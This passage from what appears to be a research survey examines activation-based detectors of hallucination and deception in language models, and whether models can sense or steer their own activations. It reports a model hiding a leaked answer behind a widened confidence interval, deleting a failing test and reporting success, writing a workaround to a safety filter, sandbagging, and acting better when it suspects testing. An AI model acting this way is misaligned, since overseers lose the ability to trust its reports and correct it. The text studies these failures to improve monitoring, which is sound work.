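On Mistral-Instruct, spilled energy scored above 0.9 on five datasets but was no better than guessing on Winobias and Winogrande, which both test how a model resolves pronouns. On the base version of Mistral, a simpler score computed from one step's logits averaged slightly higher than spilled energy (0.77 against 0.74).

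The logit baseline may have been weaker than necessary. On film reviews with Mistral-Instruct, it scored 0.22. Reversing the sign would make that 0.78, which alone would raise the baseline's average from 0.63 to about 0.70. On maths with Llama-3-Instruct, it scored 0.58, whereas Orgad and colleagues' version scored 0.89. Differences in the data or in how the two groups combined the tokens could explain the lower score, but a baseline as strong as Orgad and colleagues' would narrow the gap.

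Spilled energy also depends on knowing which tokens contain the answer. Measuring it only on those tokens raised its average AUROC by about 24%. On other tokens it often raises false alarms, especially at punctuation and at the start of a sentence, where many continuations are plausible. For open-ended questions, Minut and colleagues used a separate Mistral-7B model to extract the answer. It isn't obvious how to do this for a page of text with dozens of claims.

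### Detectors built on attention spectra

Attention lets a model draw information from earlier tokens when it processes a later one. For each pair of tokens, the model computes a weight that sets how much information passes between them. Khazem (2026), in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, tries to detect hallucinations from the overall pattern of these weights.

The method averages the weights in each layer, makes them symmetrical, and arranges them in a matrix called a graph Laplacian. The matrix's eigenvalues λ describe how well connected the tokens are. The method then applies formulas from thermodynamics to these eigenvalues. The partition function is Z(β) = Σ exp(−βλ), and the free energy is F(β) = −log Z(β)/β, where β acts as inverse temperature.

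With two tokens joined by a symmetric weight a, the eigenvalues are 0 and 2a. At β = 1, a weight of 0.5 gives a free energy of −0.31, and a weight of 0.1 gives −0.60. The free energy summarises how strongly the tokens are connected and, like spilled energy, does not measure heat or power. Khazem computes it and three similar quantities at many settings, then feeds the results to a probe. A 32-layer model gives 2,880 numbers.

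Across six models and six datasets, the probe's average AUROC was 0.763. An earlier method that used four summary numbers from the same kind of matrix scored 0.739, and the best baseline using output probabilities scored 0.639. Probes on hidden states scored 0.67 to 0.68, but those results come from other papers with different test conditions, so they don't show that attention predicts factual error better than hidden states do.

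Khazem also reports a version that needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the spacing of the eigenvalues departs from that of random symmetric matrices, and its average AUROC is 0.71. False answers depart further than correct ones on the four question-answering datasets, but the reverse is true on the two maths datasets. A user therefore needs at least a few labelled examples for each task to learn whether a high score indicates a false or a correct answer. The 0.71 average presumably uses whichever direction works for each task.

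A probe trained on Llama-3-8B and applied without retraining to five other models averaged 0.84 on the MATH-500 dataset. In the main experiment, where each probe was tested on the model it was trained on, the average for that dataset was only 0.68. Transfer should make the task harder, so these results are hard to reconcile. The transfer figures deserve little weight until someone explains the discrepancy or replicates the result.

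*HalluField* (2025), another method that borrows its terms from physics, also found that how well it separated true from false answers depended on the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. The physics-inspired scores may still be useful, but their names suggest that they apply more generally than the results show.

### Recall or truth

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) looked for signs of uncertainty in the answers of 20 models and concluded that the models could recognise the limits of their knowledge to some extent, but much less well than humans. Detectors that use internal signals rely on a similar capacity. The main objection to them is that the signals may reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, rather than whether what it learned is true.

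Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in text. A model can use that association to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which they count as correct. The same association can lead it to say that he was born there, which is false. If the model arrives at both answers in the same way, its activations may be similar for both. By contrast, when asked where an unfamiliar person was born, the model has nothing to recall and may just produce a plausible city.

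To test this, Cheang and colleagues put 12,293 factual questions to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person or thing in question and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If they changed more than the average for correct answers, the error counted as associated. Otherwise it was unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Separate detectors for each kind of error trained on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers, and the tests used 200 of each. The AUROCs for Llama were:

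| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The number of people who read a subject's Wikipedia page each month (last row) is not derived from the model's activations, yet it detects unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes do. Much of what the probes detect may therefore be the subject's obscurity. Page views and the answer's probability do not help detect associated errors, and the probes detect them only weakly.

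A test on a natural mixture of errors would hide this weakness, because the AUROC on a mixture is the average of the AUROCs on its parts, weighted by their size. Associated errors make up 16% of Llama's errors, so a detector that scored 0.69 on them and 0.93 on the rest would score 0.89 overall. The share of associated errors rises to 29% among the most popular subjects, which people are most likely to ask about.

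Training a model to admit ignorance has the same problem. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. After the same training on associated errors, it declined 33%.

The result follows partly from the study's design. By definition, associated errors depend more on attention to the subject than a typical correct answer does, so a probe on that attention was unlikely to separate the two well. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found the same similarity when they disturbed the activations at other points. Their last-token probe also read only the final layer. Orgad and colleagues got their best results at the answer tokens, often in earlier layers, and a probe placed there might do better than 0.69. The experiments cover short factual completions by two small models, so they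 don't establish how a much larger model, or one that reasons before answering, would behave.

Orgad and colleagues' results are mixed. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to predict the pattern of errors from the model's activations. The probes identified questions that produced many different answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions on which the model kept repeating the same wrong answer, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. This fits the objection, although the probes were distinguishing one pattern from all the others, not false answers from true ones.

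They also had a probe choose among the 30 answers. On some questions that the model usually got wrong but occasionally got right, the probe's choices were far more accurate than the model's normal answers, by 30 to 40 percentage points in some categories. A probe that tracked only how familiar the subject was to the model couldn't do this, because all 30 answers are about the same subject. So activations probably do contain some information about truth beyond recall, contrary to the strongest version of the objection. But the method needs a correct answer among the samples, so it can't help when the model has learned only the falsehood.

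### When the labels share the mistake

A probe can only be as accurate as the labels it is trained on. Suppose a model answers a question by saying that bats are blind, a common misconception. If the person or model labeling the answers makes the same mistake, the answer is labeled true in the training set.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 800 are true and 200 are false. The labeller shares the misconceptions repeated in 50 of the false answers, and so marks 850 answers as true and 150 as false. A probe that learns these labels perfectly gives high scores to the 150 ordinary errors and low scores to the other 850 answers, with the 50 misconceptions scattered among the true answers.

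The probe's AUROC is 1 against the labels but 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.88, against the facts, because the misconceptions rank no higher than the true answers. If the model recalls the misconceptions so readily that they score lower than every true answer, the AUROC against the facts drops to 0.75. In both cases, a threshold that separates the two labelled groups catches none of the 50 misconceptions. More data from the same labeller wouldn't help, because it would reinforce the same mistake.

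Random labelling errors usually make a good detector look worse than it is, which gives a researcher a reason to investigate. A shared misconception makes the detector look better than it is, and the test data contain no sign of the error.

Adding a second check may not help either. If the same language model serves as both the labeller and the text monitor, it misses the same 50 answers as the probe, so the two checks together catch no more than either one alone.

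Obeso and colleagues reduced this risk by having the labelling model search the web instead of relying on its memory. A human who also searched the web agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a second test, they inserted 904 factual errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling process found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. However, a web search will usually find the correct version of a fact that was altered for a test. Misconceptions that many websites repeat are harder to detect this way, and neither test was designed to cover them.

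A better test would use questions whose popular answer is known to be wrong and take the correct answers from measurements or original records. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of commonly repeated falsehoods, comes close to this. Khazem's supervised probe scored 0.75 on it and 0.86 on a more general hallucination benchmark. But Khazem graded answers to TruthfulQA's open-ended questions by exact match with a reference text, which could mark a correct answer as false because of its wording. The 0.75 may therefore partly measure how closely the model's phrasing matched the reference.

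## Whether internal signals reveal deception

A model that has learned that bats are blind and repeats it is mistaken, while a model that represents Canberra as the capital of Australia and still answers "Sydney" is lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from AISI, defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) concentrates on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome.

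A lying model may still represent the true answer while it writes the false one, so its activations could expose a lie that the text conceals. A lie detector only has to detect whether a statement conflicts with what the model believes, not whether the statement is true. But testers can't look up a model's beliefs, so they have to infer them before they can say whether a detector works.

### Probes trained on instructed lies

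*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes an early lie detector that uses no activations. The tester follows a suspect answer with a fixed set of unrelated questions, on the hypothesis that a model that has just lied will answer them differently. A classifier then checks for this difference in the probabilities of "yes" and "no". According to Cooney and colleagues, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.76 on lies that models told to achieve a goal, such as making a sale.

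Most later work starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues published in February 2025. According to Cooney and colleagues, each training example pairs a simple factual statement with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that tells the model either to be honest or to deceive. The method cuts off the last five words of each statement and trains the probe on the activations of the five tokens before the cut, at a single layer. The probe scores a new answer by averaging over the answer's tokens.

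The tests included roleplay scenarios and a simulated trading bot that acts on an inside tip and then has to explain the trade to its manager. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on these tests. It also reports that a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers caught at least 96% of deceptive responses.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this recall only by copying what looks like a mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of token scores pooled across all the harmless answers. It should have averaged the scores within each answer first, then taken the 99th percentile of those averages. When they corrected this, recall on the roleplay set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

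Pooling tokens across answers can set the threshold too low. Suppose 98 harmless answers have 100 tokens each, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two harmless answers have five tokens each, all scoring 3. The short answers supply only 10 of the 9,810 tokens, so the 99th percentile of the token scores is just under 1. The long answers average about 0.5 and fall below this threshold, but both short answers exceed it. The detector therefore flags 2% of harmless answers, although its nominal false-positive rate is 1%. Correcting the threshold doesn't change the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

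### Wider sets of lies

The probe was trained on lies that a model had been instructed to tell. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests detectors on both instructed lies and lies that a model has learned through training. Cooney and colleagues report that in many of the benchmark's settings, neither this probe nor the method based on unrelated questions did much better than chance. They add that Wang and colleagues got similarly poor results with such probes on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

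Some results are worse than chance. An AUROC below 0.5 means that a probe usually gives honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites an experiment on four models in which a probe's average AUROC on unfamiliar material fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, even though the training never targeted the probe. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.261. Another group found an AUROC of 0.374 for instructed deception.

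*The Truth Was Never Gone* suggests that a probe trained only on honest answers may learn to read the model's planned answer instead of the truth, because the two always match when the model is honest. When the model lies, they differ, and the probe's ranking reverses. In an experiment that randomised the codes in which the model gave its answers, probes trained only on honest contexts had AUROCs near 0 on deceptive ones at the final layer. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts, where the truth and the planned answer sometimes differ, reached 1.000, even on a model that had learned to answer falsely because training rewarded it.

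Cooney and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They put trivia questions to 31 open-weight models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, under 64 system prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They compared four detectors:

- the 2025 probe, retrained for each model;
- a new probe, which asks the model "did you lie in the last message?" and reads the activation at its yes or no;
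- the classifier based on unrelated questions;
- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's answer and chain of thought but not the system prompt.

All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. This is mildly encouraging, since one might expect more capable models to lie better. But the correlations come only from lies that the models were instructed to tell.

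The other half of the study used models trained to lie without an instruction. One treats every user as a woman, for example by choosing feminine endings when it translates into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English and denies doing so. The 13 trained models covered seven such behaviours, and all were built on two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so 0.5 is chance.

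| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

If the 2025 probe had kept its false-positive rate at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that it caught about 5% of the lies. Its AUROC of 0.75 means that it still ranks a random lie above a random honest answer 75% of the time, but a threshold chosen on ordinary chat is wrong for these conversations. To correct the threshold, an auditor would need examples of these lies, which an auditor of a new model doesn't have.

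Fine-tuning explains only part of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues instructed a model without that fine-tuning to keep the user's gender secret, the 2025 probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, which is chance level. It seems unable to recognise this kind of lie, whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version, so fine-tuning probably did cause its drop.

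The judge scored 0.82 on the trained lies, better than any detector in the table, but it had an advantage because the study kept only examples in which the hidden belief showed in the chain of thought. On instructed lies from Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason in writing before it answers, the judge scored 0.53 and the 2025 probe 0.84. A probe is therefore most useful where a model writes little reasoning, or where nobody trusts what it writes. The averages do not show whether a probe and a judge miss the same lies when both work.

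*Rift* (2026) gives more support for a common signature. Activations from different models have different lengths and no shared axes, so the paper describes each activation by its cosine similarity to 48 anchors that the models share. A probe trained on these similarities in Qwen detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, two other families of small models. It also transferred between languages and between templates for eliciting a lie. All of the lies were produced from templates, so the result is compatible with the failures on lies that models were trained to tell.

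Probes may detect deception better when each targets a specific type. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and attributed 70.6% of the variance in their performance to the system prompts in their training data, more than to the choice of layer or how tokens were combined. The best single probe improved on the baseline AUROC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, but this choice used the test results. On synthetic data, targeted probes often beat the baseline when the type was known beforehand. Adding variety to the training data is less promising. When Cooney and colleagues tried this, the probe's median balanced accuracy on instructed lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with large gains on some models and large losses on others.

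### Which examples count as deception

A test needs examples that someone can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough of them. Bilal Chughtai worked on both this critique and the 2025 probe, so the critique comes from within the field.

Smith and colleagues first ask whether an example of deception is strategic. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. They discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. A monitor penalised mentions of nationality, and the model learned to describe applicants of certain nationalities more critically without mentioning nationality. It might have been planning to fool the monitor, or it might have acquired a reflex for harsher adjectives. The summaries alone are not enough to tell which, and a detector that works on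 reflexes may fail on plans. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to change what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes too.

Roleplay also makes it unclear whether a model is being deceptive. One benchmark casts the model as a secret-service agent who must reassure the President after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture and calm face before declaring the facility secure. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, but the model may have been writing the fiction it was asked for. The same doubt applies to the simulated trading bot, because its prompt gives the model an elaborate persona.

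A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to get the model to drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" is false but sincere. A detector that didn't flag the statement as deceptive would then be correct, but the benchmark would count this as an error.

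Ordinary labelling errors add to these problems. One part of *Liars' Bench* adds a harmful purpose to multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and labels a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly without that purpose. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the answer keys, and it flagged the key as wrong for 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checking model also makes mistakes, but manual spot checks suggested a similar error rate in the underlying questions, and even a perfect detector would score badly against labels with that many errors.

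Researchers could use a weaker standard and try to detect any statement the model knows is false, whether or not it means to mislead. This would give them far more examples, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. Taking labels from the chain of thought is reasonable for current models, which usually need to write out a complicated deception to carry it out. But this method labels every unwritten deception as honest, so researchers can't use it to test whether a probe would catch deceptions that a reader of the text would miss.

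Cooney and colleagues faced the same circularity when they trained their models. To prove that a model was lying, they had to find its true belief somewhere, so every lie in their test was detectable by at least one method. They checked that the belief affected tasks outside the training data. The newer Qwen models acted on the intended user gender in 78% of these cases, and the maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions. An earlier model from another group, trained to believe that the user was female, assumed a male user 23% of the time, so a detector's failure on that model might be weak evidence against the detector.

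Deception that nobody deliberately built into a model would make a better test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses models that give untruthful answers on censored subjects. Asking the same model to classify its own answer was a strong baseline, and probes were a faster alternative. These answers are more natural than instructed lies, but a model that correctly classifies its own false answers does little to hide them.

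*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes the hardest test so far, in which a red team at AISI prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B for a blue team to audit. Two sandbagged, performing below their ability on certain tests, and three were harmless. The red team could give the harmless models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours studying transcripts, trying different prompts and applying deception probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models of sandbagging.

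The probes were better than the black-box methods. They correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tasks, but the odd habits also triggered them, and the blue team had trouble deciding when to trust them. In a second phase, the team could train the models. Training a sandbagger on one correct demonstration of a task restored its full performance, but this sometimes improved harmless models as well. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

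There may have been no deception for the probes to detect. The red team had trained the models directly to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not have represented themselves as sandbagging. Their result is good evidence that auditors can fail even when they use probes, but weaker evidence that probes would fail on a model that understands it is hiding something.

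### When deception is rare

As with other rare misbehaviour, most alarms about lies would be false. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses include 100 deceptive ones. A probe with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, about what the 2025 paper reported, would raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 106 would be real. The lost recall matters less than the false alarms, since the corrected recall of 73.2% would only change this to about one in 138.

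For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 harmless responses. To be 95% sure the rate is that low, a tester would need to run the probe on about 31,500 independent harmless responses and get no false alarms.

A second detector can reduce the number of alarms. Suppose a text monitor checks every response the probe flags, catches 90% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the probe's, about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, few enough for people to review. But both detectors might wrongly flag fiction or honest discussion of deception. If the monitor also flagged 20% of the probe's false alarms, about 2,000 false alarms would remain.

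Rare lies are less of a problem when judging a whole model. An auditor could ask 1,000 questions about a suspected secret. At the same error rates, a model that lied in 100 of its answers would trigger about 104 alarms, and an honest one about 10. This works only if the false-positive rate is 1% for that model on those questions. In the sandbagging audit, some harmless models behaved in ways that triggered the probes, and asking more questions wouldn't have averaged out those errors.

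### What Anthropic found inside its models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports readings from real work and training rather than from constructed lies. Anthropic chose sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, sampled transcripts during training, and flagged those where a feature's peak exceeded the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Each feature therefore flags about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set, whether or not anything is wrong. A Claude-based pipeline grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

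Anthropic also used an activation verbaliser, a model trained to turn the activation at one token into a written summary. Anthropic warns that the verbaliser can invent details, and gives weight to a concept mainly when it recurs across several tokens. The verbaliser doesn't rely on Mythos Preview's own account, but it is an earlier version of Mythos Preview and may miss the same things.

In one episode, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search query that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing where it came from, and widened the confidence interval so that the result wouldn't look suspicious. Features related to cheating and avoiding suspicion were active during the cover-up. They had not been active when the model wrote the query, which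 Anthropic took as a sign that the leak was accidental.

A reader of the transcript could have caught the cover-up, because the model wrote in its reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The activations changed only how the first step was interpreted, making a deliberate search for the answer seem less likely. That inference rests on the absence of a signal, and the autoencoder could have lacked the feature needed to reveal an intention behind the query. In a different episode, the verbaliser found reasoning about a grader at roughly 10% of tokens while the autoencoder features showed none. Anthropic suspects that its autoencoder had not learned the relevant feature.

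That other episode also shows a limit of lie detection. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, then reported that the five tests passed without mentioning the deletion. The report was misleading but apparently true, so a detector of false statements would have nothing to flag. But a feature for self-aware rule-breaking was active as the model deleted the file.

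However, a feature for a concept can be strongly active when a model recognises a danger as well as when it decides to go ahead, so the feature doesn't measure intent. When a safety filter blocked the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, the model wrote a workaround, and features for secrecy and evasion became active. Yet the verbaliser's summaries suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. In another experiment, Anthropic strengthened a feature for unsafe code while the model was searching for credentials it didn't have, and the model often stopped and refused to continue.

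The most useful readings concerned the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic found signs of this awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in its automated audits, after removing scenarios that mentioned testing. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In most of the turns with signs of awareness, the model had written nothing about being tested, so reading its text alone would have missed them. In about 2,700 turns of ordinary internal coding work, the rate was roughly 0.3%. The exact rates are uncertain because a separate probe for this awareness agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

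To test whether the awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic subtracted the corresponding directions from the activations of an early version and repeated the audits. Misbehaviour increased moderately, mostly as cooperation with human misuse, so the original audit scores were somewhat too favourable. The rate was still lower than for the older Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without modification, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

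Internal evidence changed the assessment more in an earlier case. Henry reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said it suspected a test in over 80% of them. When Anthropic suppressed internal directions associated with this suspicion, misbehaviour rose to as much as 8 or 9%, though it stayed at 5% or below in most settings. Steering along random directions had no such effect. The original score of zero therefore partly reflected the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Even so, the steered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, whose rate was about 11%.

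Anthropic attributed the change in its overall risk rating to its models' behaviour. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, rated the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5 as very low and found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models in cybersecurity evaluations.

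### Long agentic tasks

In December 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind judged that most current methods do badly on the behaviours that now matter most. Henry, who quotes their statement, says they meant behaviour involving large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought. Most evidence for deception probes comes from much simpler material, such as trivia questions and single answers.

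The length of a transcript alone makes deception harder to detect. Using a probe's peak score instead of its average keeps a long transcript from diluting the signal of a short deception, but each additional token is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a probe wrongly fires on one harmless token in a million, and its errors at different tokens are independent. It would raise at least one false alarm in 63% of harmless transcripts of one million tokens, and in 95% of those of three million. Errors at neighbouring tokens are usually related, so the real figures would be lower, but they could still be far too high for the transcripts of many millions of tokens that METR had to review.

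Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview is partial counter-evidence. Anthropic read activations from a large model during multi-step coding sessions and found episodes worth investigating. The method is more like a search for leads than a detector with a known error rate. The system card presents selected episodes and doesn't estimate how many cover-ups the pipeline missed. Anthropic could measure this by planting known cover-ups in long tasks and comparing how many the features flag with how many a text-only monitor finds.

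## Whether a model can alter its internal readings

A deception probe has integrity with respect to a model only if the model can't set the probe's score. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) explains why many researchers expect activation probes to meet this condition. A model can fool a monitor that reads text just by writing innocent-looking reasoning, but to fool one that reads activations, it would have to control what its internal representations encode. Henry adds that a model has to represent a concept before it can act on it or avoid it.

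### The argument and its weak points

A model outputs tokens, but its activations are computed from its weights and the tokens so far, so it has no direct way to set an activation to a value of its choice. It can still influence them indirectly. Whatever an agent writes becomes part of its context and changes its later activations, and training changes the weights that produce all of them.

The next claim is that a deception must be represented somewhere in the model. There is good reason to believe a weak version of this, because a standard language model's output depends on the input only through the activations at any given layer, taken over all the tokens so far. If a model reliably tells the truth to users who can check its answer and lies to those who can't, its activations at every layer must differ between the two cases. However, the difference need not amount to a representation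 of deceiving anyone. For example, a model trained to give everybody the false answer "Sydney" may do so by reflex, without any plan to deceive.

Even if the representation exists, it may lie outside what the instrument measures. The two-number probe described earlier, with weights (2, −2) and an offset of −2, gives the activations (3, 0) and (5, 2) the same weighted sum, 4, so its output doesn't distinguish them. In Gemma-2-2B, a linear probe measures one direction and misses the other 2,303. A signal can also depend on the data. Henry cites a 2021 study in which a BERT neuron seemed to encode one simple concept, but the pattern disappeared on a different dataset.

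Finally, the probe's weights stay fixed while the network can change. Suppose the direction that separates lies from honest answers rotates by an angle θ during further training, but the size of the separation stays the same. The gap between the probe's average scores for lies and for honest answers then shrinks in proportion to cos θ, falling to half at 60 degrees and to zero at 90. A newly fitted probe might work as well as the old one did, but fitting it requires new labelled examples.

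Baldelli and colleagues review work in which models learned to evade some activation monitors after researchers trained or instructed them to do so. An operator can more easily alter the software that copies out the activations, much as it could forge a chip's telemetry. For a model without such training, the question is whether it can detect its own internal states and change them on purpose.

### Detecting an injected concept

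*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can detect a change to their activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activation after the request "Tell me about" a word, such as "bread", and subtracted the average activation for other words to get a vector that represents the word. Lindsey then told the model that an experimenter might inject a thought into its network, added the vector to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it detected anything.

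An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning that concept. Without the last condition, a model could have noticed an odd word in its own answer and inferred that a concept had been injected.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one, which still allows a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The injections didn't produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so they didn't simply make the model more agreeable. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had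 recognised the concept.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with 500 concepts on open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, to find which part of training produces the ability. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, claimed to detect an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one. Across checkpoints of another model, OLMo, false alarms dropped to nearly zero only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

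Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. By default, the model denied that anything had happened. They read its activations with the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to the activations of earlier layers, and found clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible made it report far more of the injections.

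| Study and model | Condition | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | Best layer and strength | About 20%, concept also named | 0 in 100 trials |
| Macar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | Base model | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Macar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | After assistant training | 10.8% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | Same, with the refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
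| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen 32B | Default prompt | 0.3% | Not given |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen 32B | With the document on introspection | 39.9% | 0.6% higher than by default |

The fourth row comes from an edit to the assistant model's activations. Macar and colleagues suspected that training a model to refuse requests also teaches it to deny having internal states, so they removed the direction associated with refusals, and detection rose about sixfold. When they instead added one small trained vector to the model, detection of unfamiliar concepts rose by 75 percentage points without a meaningful increase in false alarms. Today's modest success rates are therefore a poor guide to what slightly different training might produce, and a model's denial is weak evidence that it detected nothing.

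Identifying a concept is harder than detecting that something has changed. If all nine possible concepts were equally likely, a perfect answer would carry about 3.2 bits of information. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured 0.61 bits by default and 1.05 bits with the document.

These results matter most for safety tests that edit activations, such as Anthropic's suppression of test awareness. A model might behave differently because it notices the edit, and Baldelli and colleagues cite work in which models noticed steering and recovered from it. A probe only copies the activations without changing the computation, and none of these experiments gives a reason to think that a model can detect a probe.

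### Controlling activations on request

A model might still change a reading that it cannot detect, for instance because its training data described probes or because someone tells it the score. Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence and either think or not think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about it had a similar effect. When told not to think about it, most models still represented it more strongly than other unrelated words.

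Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, borrowed a method from neuroscience called neurofeedback, in which people watch a measurement of their own brain activity and learn to change it. They showed Llama and Qwen models up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behaviour. Each came with a label, 0 or 1, computed from the model's own activations along one direction. The models then had to do one of three things:

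- predict the label of a new sentence;
- write a sentence that would produce a given label;
- shift their activations towards a given label while the experimenters supplied the sentence.

The models could do all three to some extent, but control was much weaker when they didn't choose the sentence. They did best on a direction fitted to separate moral from immoral sentences. On directions without a clear meaning, they did better when the direction explained more of the variance in the activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can report and control only a small part of their activation space, and recommend that monitors read directions that models control less well. This advice is hard to follow because the most controllable direction was a simple probe for a morally relevant property, the kind of direction a safety monitor would be built to read.

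The results don't necessarily show that a model has any special access to its activations. When the examples labelled 1 are all about kindness, an outsider who sees only the text can guess what to write next. Lindsey raises this objection and thinks it also applies when the experimenters supply the sentence, since the model may still be preparing to write a kind one. Lindsey's own experiment has a similar weakness. On reporting, as opposed to control, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) went further by changing a model's internal state directly to see whether its report would change too. It describes the results as preliminary evidence that models monitor their beliefs.

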